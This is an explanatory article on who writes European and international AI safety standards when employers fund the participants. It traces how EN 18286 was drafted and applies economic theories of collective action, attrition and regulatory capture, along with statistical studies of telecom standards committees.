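# Who writes AI safety standards when employers pay the participants

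## How AI standards are written and who pays the writers

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, test methods or definitions that its writers have agreed on, so that manufacturers, buyers and inspectors can work from the same terms. For example, standards specify the size of shipping containers and the signals that mobile phones exchange with masts. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Standards for artificial intelligence deal largely with how a company assesses a system's risks, tests it, keeps records of it and lets a person step in when it goes wrong.

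Two committees write many of the standards for AI. SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC, drafts international standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, has drafted European standards since 2021, including those meant to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

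Standards bodies usually do not pay the people who write their standards. Most of the work is employer-sponsored participation, meaning that the participant's employer or client funds it through salary, travel and fees. This is done openly and within the rules. Committees need people who know how AI systems are built, and many of those people work for firms that build them. But some employers can afford to fund far more of this work than others. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participation in standards work comes from large multinationals that can sustain teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. The paper bases this on earlier legal scholarship on standardisation, not on a count of JTC 21's members.

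### One standard, from request to publication

EN 18286 is the first standard that JTC 21 completed in support of the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to control the design, documentation and upkeep of its AI systems.

A standard usually begins as a proposal that committee members vote to take up. The European AI standards began instead with a request from the European Commission, written by officials on public salaries, which in May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Their joint committee, JTC 21, could in principle have adopted an international text, since SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, had a management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, ready in 2023. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had ruled this out because ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ fundamentally in what they mean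 by "risk" and in what the management system is for. ISO's management standards generally define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as harm to people's health, safety or rights, so the choice of drafting committee can determine whose losses a company has to manage.

Next, a working group drafts the standard. JTC 21 gave the text to its Working Group 2, which covers operational aspects. The convenor and the editor have more say than the group's other members. The convenor runs the meetings and judges whether there is consensus, which requires that no one sustains opposition on important points but doesn't require unanimity. The editor holds the draft and turns decisions into wording. Both jobs take a lot of time, and volunteers have to fill them. In a CEN-CENELEC presentation, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization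 Request*, the committee's managers appealed for people "who can write" to serve as editors and people who can build consensus to serve as convenors.

Public money seems to have paid for at least part of the convenor's work on EN 18286. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, convenes Working Group 2. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that gives grants to standards experts, lists one of its fellows as convenor in the EN 18286 entry of *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Other experts in the group depended for funding on whoever employed or hired them.

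Experts and national bodies then comment on the draft clause by clause and propose replacement wording, and the working group has to accept, amend or reject each proposal. In December 2025, the group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the separate risk management draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Most of the work that employers pay for is writing comments and attending meetings to defend them. Commission officials also comment, but they have no vote and do not draft. About a dozen of them reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025, and seven sit in JTC 21 as observers.

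Outsiders can read a draft standard and object to it during public enquiry. JTC 21's draft of EN 18286 went out for enquiry in October 2025, with comments due by 22 January 2026. Anyone in a member country may comment through the national standards body, at their own expense, without belonging to it. A national "mirror committee", which follows the European committee, then decides what the country will submit and how it will vote. In Germany, this was done by a group on foundational standards and conformity at the national body DIN, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In slides published by the Council of the EU, JTC 21's secretariat asks national bodies to ensure that their comments reflect a national consensus. The national body pays the staff who run the mirror committee, and the other members mostly attend on their employers' time.

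The last step inside CEN and CENELEC is the Formal Vote, in which each national body approves or rejects the finished text. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Later AI standards may skip this vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two boards adopted in October 2025 under pressure over delays. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, there is no Formal Vote, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. A seat in the drafting group is therefore worth more, because an outsider who spots a flaw during the enquiry can help vote the draft down or hope for a second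 edition, but cannot get the first edition changed.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July 2026 and already called it a harmonised standard. Its legal effect came later, because the Commission first had to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation, dates that effect to 14 October 2026.

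### Individuals, companies and countries

Standards bodies differ in whom they admit as members, and an employer has to seek influence in a different place in each.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the core protocols of the internet, is open to any individual who joins a mailing list. Participants speak for themselves and do not vote. Instead, the chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means that the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. A company cannot buy a seat, but it can pay engineers to write drafts, travel to meetings, and serve as chairs or as area directors, the senior engineers who supervise the groups. The IETF does not pay salaries for these posts, so anyone who wants one needs a sponsor or independent means.

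The members of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, are organisations such as manufacturers, network operators, research institutes and public authorities. Fees rise with turnover, and when a committee cannot agree and has to vote, the votes of members in higher fee classes count for more. 3GPP, the partnership of ETSI and similar bodies that specifies mobile networks, also works through member companies, and a corporate group can enrol several subsidiaries, each with a vote. In both bodies, delegates openly speak for their employers, and a company gains influence by sending more delegates, submitting more proposals and getting its people elected as chairs. Proposals carry the member company's name, so researchers can count how many each company submits. ETSI states in its 2025 report on its duties under EU law that national bodies have access to all its drafts.

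Countries belong to ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC through their national standards bodies. ISO gives every participating country one vote, while CEN and CENELEC take population into account. Companies have no formal standing, but in practice they can take part through their staff. Employees can join a mirror committee and help to write the national position, and a multinational can have staff do this in every country where it has an office. Some of these committees are small. Luxembourg's AI committee had 28 delegates in July 2026, so a handful of people with the same employer or the same interest could in principle decide a national vote. National bodies also nominate the experts in the working groups, who speak in a personal capacity, and an employer may supply a group's convenor or editor. Work done in SC 42 can also reach JTC 21, which can adopt SC 42's texts. Lewis and colleagues point out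 that experts from all over the world write those texts, which may further dilute the influence of weaker European participants.

The national model also makes it hard to identify who pays an expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but gives no other affiliation. Consultants' clients are also hard to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this in 2025 and asked for the same rules as the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude every expert whose company provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency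 and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration but encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Why the wording matters in law

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, a product that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts a product must show that it does not conform. A provider may show compliance in some other way, but it must then make the whole case itself.

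Since 1985, EU legislators have relied on laws that set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern by requiring the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without specifying that level. Lewis and colleagues explain that providers certify their own compliance for most of the stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk. A harmonised standard could therefore be the most precise measure anyone applies to these systems before they go on sale.

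The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, and it can write its own "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it had no plan to do so. It says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal objectives, and in the same reply it called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". The EU's Court of Justice has held since 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only after a standard is cited. On that reading, the public's right to read the law does not cover drafts, minutes or expert contributions.

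The AI Act's timetable depends on the committee's labour. The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, and they missed that deadline. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025 with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC's newsletter reported. The Parliament and the Council then postponed some of the law's duties. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one of its reasons. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028.

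In October 2026 the European Commission proposed rules to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Which of them are safety standards

Many AI standards have little to do with safety. For example, JTC 21 is working on a taxonomy of computer-vision tasks. The standards relevant here govern how a provider finds, limits or controls the harm a system might do. The European entries below are current as of 21 October 2026, and the SC 42 entries as of July 2026.

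| Subject | Main text | Committee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | In development |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 series | SC 42 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 and ISO/IEC 42105 | JTC 21 and SC 42 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | JTC 21 | In development |
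| Frontier-model risk | No standard requested; the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | None | Code available, without presumption of conformity |

Only one of the standards the Commission requested was finished, and it deals with a company's procedures. The drafts that deal more directly with the system's behaviour were unfinished. The cybersecurity text had gone back for a thorough rewrite in late 2025, after the Commission found that it did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

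By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It instead points their providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that did not come from JTC 21 but covers some of the same ground as the standards. Under the Code, providers are asked to decide who inside the company oversees a severe risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who gives independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out this scheme in detail. Evidence about standards committees therefore applies directly to high-risk systems such as hiring software, but only by analogy to frontier models, at least until the Commission requests a standard for them.

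### Taking part, winning and doing harm

Companies pay most of the people who write AI standards. Showing that companies therefore get the rules they want at the public's expense would require answering three separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

Membership lists, attendance records and surveys, where available, can show who takes part in writing a standard. If a high share of participants are company employees, those employees had the opportunity to shape the text, but they did not necessarily agree with one another. A chip maker, a bank and a hospital supplier may want quite different things from the same clause.

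To find out whose proposals win, one has to compare what each participant asked for with the final text. Counting participants is a poor substitute, because a single editor may have more influence than twenty silent attendees, and a company can also win by keeping a subject off the agenda.

Judging whether the public is worse off when employers pay the people who write standards requires a measure of outcomes, such as injuries, prices, security failures or wrongful refusals, and some idea of what a differently funded committee would have written. Knowing whose proposal prevailed is not enough, because a company's proposal may prevail on the strength of its engineering, and a standard that every consumer group supported may still fail to prevent harm. For AI, outcome data barely exist yet, since the high-risk duties that these standards are meant to support do not begin to apply until December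 2027.

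## What theory predicts when interested firms supply the labour

Economists have studied for decades what happens when people affected by a decision must pay to take part in making it. Their models suggest that this cost affects who comes to a standards committee and how long each side can keep up an objection. What delegates say there also depends on how closely they must follow their employers' interests.

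### Who finds a seat worth paying for

People who share an interest often fail to act on it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) attributes this to benefits that reach everyone in a group, including those who contributed nothing, because each member then does best to let the others contribute. A small group can escape this problem when one member would gain enough to make providing the whole benefit alone worthwhile.

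In an invented example, a draft standard for hiring software contains a clause that requires vendors to test their results separately for each group of job applicants. The clause would cost one large vendor €20 million. It would be worth €3 to each of 20 million applicants, or €60 million in all, because it would spare some of them a wrongful rejection. A seat on the committee costs €150,000 in salary and travel over the life of the project.

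The vendor will send a delegate, because even a one per cent chance of getting the clause removed is worth €200,000 to it, and a seat costs €150,000. No applicant will pay that much to protect €3. Together the applicants have three times as much at stake as the vendor and could buy a seat for less than a cent each, but nobody can make them pay, and those who don't pay benefit from the clause anyway. If one applicant in a thousand contributed the full €3, the total would be €60,000, less than half the cost of a seat.

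According to Olson, a member will pay the full cost alone if its share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain. Here the cost is €150,000 and the gain is €60 million, so the applicants' side needs a member who would receive more than one four-hundredth of the gain. A large employer that buys the software and fears discrimination claims might qualify. It could then be the applicants' only ally on the committee, though its interests only partly match theirs.

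Small businesses have the same difficulty as applicants. If the €20 million fell on 200 small vendors at €100,000 each, a seat would not be worth buying for any of them. Where several large vendors dislike a clause, Olson expected the one with the most to lose to bear most of the cost of opposing it, while the others benefit without paying. A single delegate from a dominant firm may therefore be serving the interests of a whole industry, which a count of delegates would not show.

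Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson (2008) explains in the dictionary entry *collective action* that they usually rely on "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Companies on a standards committee have some of these, such as early sight of the drafts. Consumers mostly have none, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly in consumers' interests. He also conceded that his theory was not much use for studying charities. Conviction or a public grant can lead a consumer delegate to attend, so the theory predicts low, subsidised attendance on the public's side rather than none.

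Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, expect firms with a vested interest in a particular solution to take more than their share of the seats on standards bodies, because active participants pay for staff and travel while everyone else can free-ride.

### Who can afford to keep objecting

Under the consensus rule, a participant with a seat can block a proposal only by sustaining an objection, which can take months of meetings, redrafting and replies. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, in which both sides keep spending time and effort until one gives up and loses. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared such a committee with a market in which firms act first and hope that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to end in a common standard, and it did better overall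 even after they allowed for the value of speed.

In the simplest version, two sides with the same stakes know everything about each other. Each side gains v if the committee adopts its proposal instead of its rival's, and loses c for each month of delay. If its opponent concedes at a rate of λ per month, waiting a little longer brings an expected gain of λv per month and a loss of c. A side would never concede if λv were larger than c, and would concede at once if it were smaller, so the contest can continue only if the two are equal. Each side therefore concedes at the rate c/v. Since either side may concede first, the contest ends at the rate 2c/v and lasts v/(2c) months on average.

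With v at €12 million and c at €0.5 million, each side has roughly a one in 24 chance of giving up in any month, and the average wait is 12 months. Over that year the two sides together lose €12 million, the full value of the prize. Halving c would not reduce the total loss, because the average wait would double to 24 months. Farrell and Simcoe likewise doubt that committees can shorten disputes by meeting more often, at least where the work is mostly bargaining.

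Suppose the stakes and monthly costs stay the same, but one side is a consumer group whose grant runs out after three months, and the vendor on the other side knows this. The vendor can be sure of winning €12 million by spending at most €1.5 million, so it has no reason to concede. The consumer group can work this out too. Staying would cost it €0.5 million a month without changing the result, so it does best to drop the objection on the first day. The vendor wins without spending anything on the dispute, and the minutes record no sustained opposition.

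This simple version exaggerates. If the vendor doesn't know how much money the group has, the group can bluff, and the dispute may last up to three months. People may also fight less than the theory assumes. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that players in laboratory wars of attrition systematically bid too little. Company delegates might be more stubborn, since they are spending their employer's money. Budgets would still matter if these numbers were different. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, showed that caps on what each side can spend matter a good deal to the outcome. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, expects large differences between members to end a dispute quickly, in favour of the side with better technology, more resources or stronger incentives.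 A long dispute is therefore more likely to involve two evenly matched, well-funded sides than one dominant side.

Attrition can also select the better proposal. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, each side knows how good its own proposal is but cannot prove it to the other. The side with the better proposal gains more from winning, so it waits longer, and the other side drops out. The resulting delay grows in proportion to "vested interest", defined as the winner's share of the benefit minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. When vested interest is strong, it can be more efficient for a neutral member to break the deadlock, even by tossing a coin. Attrition selects the better proposal only if quality alone determines which side waits longer. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to get a standard, in which case the process may favour large firms'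 proposals.

Members of real committees can also trade. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve from round to round, so some delay is useful. The member with the best proposal can offer concessions to the others, who must all agree. Delay becomes wasteful only if members care whose proposal wins and concessions are inefficient, so that giving up €1 million brings the other side less than €1 million. Simcoe predicts that delay will grow with the private benefit of winning, and the paper's estimates for the IETF support this. Simcoe also predicts that delay will shrink as concessions become more efficient, and that the private benefit will lengthen delay most where concessions are least efficient.

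One common concession is to make a requirement optional. Farrell and Simcoe mention a deadlock over modem standards in the 1980s that ended when the committee included both competing protocols in the standard. This reduced compatibility somewhat. If a safety standard makes a test optional, vendors can skip it, including the one that needs it most.

Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides would rather have either proposal than no standard, which may be wrong for AI. EU legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. A vendor that would rather not have those duties could gain from delay, so c, its loss from delay, would be zero or negative and it would never need to concede. A vendor that wants the legal protection of a harmonised standard loses from delay.

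### What an employee is free to say

In these models, each committee member has a single interest, but real delegates also have professional opinions, which can conflict with the interests of the employers who pay them.

Suppose the vendor's delegate is a testing engineer who concludes that the clause on separate testing is right. Saying so would satisfy her conscience and earn her the respect of other engineers, which is worth R to her. But there is a probability p that her employer finds out and minds, in which case she would lose a promotion or her place on the committee, a loss she values at K. She speaks up if R is greater than p times K. Publishing the committee's discussions could make her more or less likely to speak up. An open mailing list like the IETF's raises R, because more of her peers can see what she did, but it also raises p, because her employer can read the list.

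She can also say nothing. Then she doesn't have to defend something she thinks is wrong, and her employer is unlikely to punish her. But because consensus requires only that nobody keeps objecting, her silence may help the vendor almost as much as her support would. The committee also loses the person best placed to confirm that the test is feasible.

This can happen without any instructions from the employer. The employer decides whom to send and whose travel to keep funding, and it will probably prefer people who already agree with it. Those people can be sincere, since years of work on one company's products shape what an engineer regards as practical. Employers also have a reason to allow some independence, because a delegate who only repeats the company's position will persuade few colleagues. A sensible employer might therefore leave its experts free on most questions and hold them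 to its position on the few that could cost it a lot of money. Theory cannot show how often employees feel a conflict between their own judgment and their employer's position, so finding out requires surveys and interviews.

### What counts as capture

If these pressures move a standard towards what vendors want, critics are likely to call it capture. The idea goes back to Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Fifty years later, a retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket still recommends the article but names overclaiming as its first weakness.

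Capture here means a lasting shift of rules away from the public interest and towards an industry's interest, caused by that industry's own action. This definition follows *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which requires three things of anyone who alleges capture. They must give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer predicted that the US railroad regulator would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, although it shows only what one interested observer expected.

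Whether a vendor's victory counts as capture depends on how one defines the public interest. One can define it as society's total gains minus its losses. If the vendor gets the testing clause removed, it saves €20 million and the applicants lose €60 million, so society is €40 million worse off. But if four such vendors saved €80 million between them and the applicants still lost €60 million, society would be €20 million better off, and the vendors' victory would not count as capture. One can instead take the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, as Carpenter suggests in ProMarket. If the AI Act implies separate testing, a standard without it falls short however much the vendors save. This second approach seems more workable for harmonised standards, because the Commission has to compare the text with the law anyway.

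Much of what companies do on committees would fail at least one of Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. An engineer who shows that a proposed test gives random results, and offers one that works, has influenced the text through expertise, and the public gains. A vendor that campaigns for a longer transition period is lobbying. It acts with intent, but it may lose the argument or be right. A standard can also favour vendors without anyone intending it, because nobody could afford to come and speak for the applicants. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, although the applicants would be just as badly off.

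Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new one. A diluted AI standard could be either. It might get careless vendors to do at least some testing, or it might give them a presumption of conformity for products that an authority would otherwise challenge. Stigler's followers worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make rules lighter or enforcement weaker. They think firms can unite more easily behind lighter rules, which save money for all of them, than behind barriers that help some firms and hurt others.

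In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a further route, which she called information capture. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company can gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else has time to digest, even if all of it is true. A standards committee that must answer every comment has the same weakness. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 400 requests that faced JTC 21's risk management group would take 100 hours to read. Five full-time specialists could split the work and finish in two and a half days, while a volunteer with four hours a week would need almost six months. The reading would take just as long whoever filed the requests and whatever their reasons, so a large number of comments does not by itself prove capture.

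### Why industry labour may do less harm than this suggests

Much of what a committee needs to know about AI systems exists only inside the companies that build them. Their engineers have seen the systems fail, and they know which tests catch the failures and what those tests cost. Outsiders might write a test that nobody can run, or one that every vendor passes while the real fault goes unnoticed, and either mistake would hurt the applicants. Other delegates have interests too. Carpenter and Moss accept that labour unions and activists can also capture a regulator.

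This argument is weakest where only the vendor can check its claims. If a company tells the committee that separate testing would cost €20 million, and no university, auditor or competitor has the data to dispute that, the committee has to take the figure on trust. Knowing how a system works also doesn't settle how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

Rival companies supply some of the missing scrutiny. A vendor that gets its patented method into a standard raises costs for its competitors, who have the money and knowledge to object. Companies that sell testing services gain from stricter requirements, and banks and hospitals that buy AI systems may want vendors to take on more of the duties. Olson thought particular industries had disproportionate power over matters that concerned only them, but that business as a whole did not, because it was too large a group to organise well. Company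 staff could hold nine in ten seats on a committee with such mixed interests without any one company getting its way.

Rivalry between vendors stops working as a check when they all want the same thing. They may disagree about which test to use and still agree that it should be optional. Farrell and Simcoe describe the general problem: participants compete over shares of the industry's gains, but all of them want those gains to be large, and the gains may come at the expense of users, who are usually absent. Large vendors might also share an interest in burdensome requirements, even ones that do nothing for safety, because the burden is heavier for small rivals. Paperwork that costs €2 million a year takes 0.02 per cent of revenue from a vendor with sales of €10 billion and 20 per cent from one with sales of €10 million.

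A bad voluntary standard can also fail, because nobody has to use it. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) draws on a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a company with a technology to promote can take it to a friendly standards body, which will probably endorse it, or to a more respected one, whose endorsement will persuade users. A body that always gave vendors what they wanted would soon have little credibility to offer them. (Simcoe discloses paid consulting for Apple and Microsoft on related issues.) The argument is persuasive for a connector or a wireless protocol, which is useless unless many others adopt it.

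The argument that users will refuse a poor standard is much less persuasive for hiring software, because the employer chooses the product and the applicant who may suffer from it has no say. The presumption of conformity weakens this check further by giving vendors good reason to follow a harmonised standard even if customers think little of it. The drafters must then satisfy the Commission, whose review has to replace much of the discipline that users' refusal would otherwise provide. That review has some force, as the rewriting of the cybersecurity draft showed, but the Commission's staff is so small that an excess of information would overwhelm it.

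### Testable predictions

If the theory is right, committee records, drafts and interviews should show the following:

- Attendance follows the stake of each member, not the total stake of the group. Large vendors and specialist suppliers come at their own expense, while consumers and small firms are mostly absent unless someone else pays. Regular attendance by unsubsidised consumer groups would count against this.
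- Disputes last longest between well-funded sides with rival methods. Where one side is poor, they end early, often without a recorded objection.
- Poorly funded participants abandon objections sooner than companies do, even when the objections are equally sound. Money that keeps one delegate in place until the end of a dispute should therefore achieve more than the same money spread over single visits by several people.
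- Experts who change employers also change their positions on clauses that affect the two employers differently. If their positions stay the same, the employer's hold is weaker than the theory suggests.
- Employees depart from their employer's line mostly on cheap questions. On expensive ones they are more likely to fall silent than to contradict it.
- Company proposals succeed more often when vendors are united, for example on making a duty optional, than when they are choosing between rival methods.
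- Companies send more people, and fight harder, once a standard is due to have legal force.
- Where there is capture, drafts fall short of the law repeatedly and in the direction that companies asked for. Shortfalls that run in both directions would point to error or haste instead.

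## Statistical studies of telecom standards committees

Telecom committees are convenient for testing such predictions because researchers can use companies' signed proposals, attendance lists, and patent records that show some of what each company gained. In 1990, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first quantitative studies of how standards committees choose between technologies. They examined what made a committee more likely to adopt a solution sponsored by a coalition of firms.

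Leiponen (2005) reports in *Clubs and Standards* that a solution did better when its sponsors were larger firms and when they submitted more technical contributions to the committee. Market power among the technology's buyers also mattered. Neither technical superiority nor the installed base (equipment already in use) had a significant effect. Leiponen takes this as a sign that standard-setting is political and that large firms with market power tend to dominate it.

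Committees may care about merit more than this suggests. Technical superiority is hard to measure, and a rough measure can miss a real effect. Poor proposals may also drop out before any coalition forms behind them, leaving only fairly good ones to fight over. The link with written contributions is the most relevant to who pays for standards work, since a contribution takes little except an expert's time. But a firm might write more contributions because it has more staff to spare, or because it has more worth saying.

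### Telling presence from merit

A company with better technology gains more from a standard that uses it, so it will probably send more people and write more proposals. If the standard adopts its technology, the reason could be the technology, the people or both. Success can also lead to participation, as when a company sends engineers to defend a method it already has in a draft.

A simple count can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose an extra delegate has no effect, each point of technical quality wins a company four clauses, and companies have half a point more quality for each extra delegate. A researcher who counts only delegates and clauses will find that each delegate seems to win two clauses. In general, the apparent effect of a delegate is b + gd, where b is the true effect (here 0), g is the effect of a point of quality (here 4), and d is the extra quality that goes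 with one more delegate (here 0.5).

Researchers can try to measure quality and hold it constant, but this works only as well as the measure. They can also compare each company with itself over several years. This controls for anything about the company that stays the same, such as a long-standing lead in radio engineering, but not for a burst of new inventions in the year it also hired more delegates. Events that changed a company's presence for reasons unrelated to its technology provide more convincing evidence.

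### Agreements made outside the committee

Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) uses events of this kind to study 3GPP, the partnership that specifies mobile networks. It examines industry consortia, associations that companies set up to develop or promote a technology. Some 3GPP members joined dozens of them.

Before submitting a proposal to 3GPP, a company can use a consortium to build support, bargain over the main trade-offs and polish the text. In the 2005 paper, Leiponen thought this could speed up 3GPP's decisions but also shut out small firms and rival groups. By the time they saw a specification, it could be so far advanced that they would struggle to rally support for reopening it.

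That earlier paper compared 3GPP members with one another over a single period. Firms whose requests and proposals succeeded belonged to more consortia than less successful firms, even after Leiponen controlled for size, patents, industry and private alliances. Leiponen warned that a single-period comparison could not establish cause, because successful firms might be the ones that everybody wants in a consortium.

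Leiponen's 2008 study followed firms over time and found that taking part in consortia increased a firm's contributions to new 3GPP specifications. The connections a firm made there also helped it with change requests, which are formal proposals to alter a specification already in progress. The study used a merger between consortia and the entry of Asian firms, both of which could change whom a company met in its consortia without any decision on its part. This makes it less likely that the company's own improving technology explains the results.

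This is the strongest design among the telecom studies described here, though the merger is probably a cleaner test than the arrival of the Asian firms, which could also have changed what existing members wanted from 3GPP. The main weakness is in the outcomes it measures. A contribution is an attempt to shape the text, and not all attempts succeed. Change requests range from critical input to spelling corrections, as RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents* points out, so a company could top a count of them without having changed much.

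The events also changed connections outside the committee, not the number of people a company could afford to send to it. The study therefore supports the claim that some of companies' influence in an open committee comes from preparation in meetings elsewhere. A group that gets a grant for a committee seat may still be absent from those meetings. Leiponen advised policymakers to keep consortia open to everyone in the industry and to ensure that fees do not exclude small firms.

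### Hiring an experienced delegate

Delegates also build connections inside the committee that they can take to a new job. Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Social Capital for Hire?*, asked whether a company gains influence by hiring a well-connected delegate. They studied two committees that wrote mobile-phone standards for the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a US trade association. The attendance lists from 1991 to 2000 covered 936 meetings and 2,187 people. From these lists and patent filings, they identified 301 job moves between the 186 companies in their final sample.

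Each company had one vote regardless of how many people it sent, though some sent as many as 13 to a single meeting. Dokko and Rosenkopf scored people and companies by how often they attended meetings with others. They measured a company's influence in two ways, by the number of formal projects that contained its patents and by the number that had one of its employees as editor. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.16, so they probably reflect different kinds of influence.

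Companies that hired better-connected delegates had more projects containing their patents and more editorships the following year. The coefficient was 0.02 for both measures. A company whose new hires scored one standard deviation higher could expect about 50 per cent more projects on each measure, from an average of 0.16 a year. Ten more points on a 100-point scale for the company's own attendance record went with about 35 per cent more projects containing its patents and about 80 per cent more editorships.

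Dokko and Rosenkopf argue that hiring works by making the company better connected, but their coefficients suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the effect. A one-point increase in the new hires' score raised the company's score by 0.06, and a one-point increase in the company's score raised the logarithm of its expected number of patent projects by 0.03. Multiplying the two gives 0.0018, about a tenth of the overall effect of 0.02. The calculation is rough because the coefficients are rounded and come from different models. Still, much of the effect could have other explanations, including whatever led the company to hire an experienced delegate.

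The study also only partly addresses the problem of merit. When Dokko and Rosenkopf estimated how hiring affects a company's connections, they compared each company with itself. They did not do this for influence, because the method would have dropped every company that never had a patent in a project or an editor's post. Instead, they relied on controls such as patent counts, company size and experience. A company with better technology than its patent count suggests could therefore seem to owe its influence to its delegates.

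Dokko and Rosenkopf's interviews make the main idea more plausible. One committee member who had recently changed jobs said his new employer knew he had the knowledge and connections to push favourable standards through. Another said delegates commonly admitted in side conversations that "this is not what I believe" and explained that they were following the company that paid them. Colleagues seem able to trust delegates personally while knowing that the position they argue for is the employer's. Dokko and Rosenkopf had no data on the positions delegates took, so they could not test whether people who changed employers also changed their minds.

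A company that lost a delegate did not reliably lose influence, perhaps because former colleagues stayed in touch. Editors may be an exception, because at the TIA they kept the post when they changed employers, so a company could gain some control over a draft by hiring its editor. Of the people who changed employers, 6.3 per cent were editors, compared with 2.7 per cent of those who stayed. Participants told Dokko and Rosenkopf that editors used the position to shape drafts, though others could contest what they wrote.

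New connections helped companies most when they had few representatives, and the results were much the same among the 75 companies that had fewer than 1,000 employees at some point. One experienced delegate might therefore do more than several newcomers for a small organisation with little money. But the study covered only companies, and a consumer group would have to fund the salary of someone companies also want to hire.

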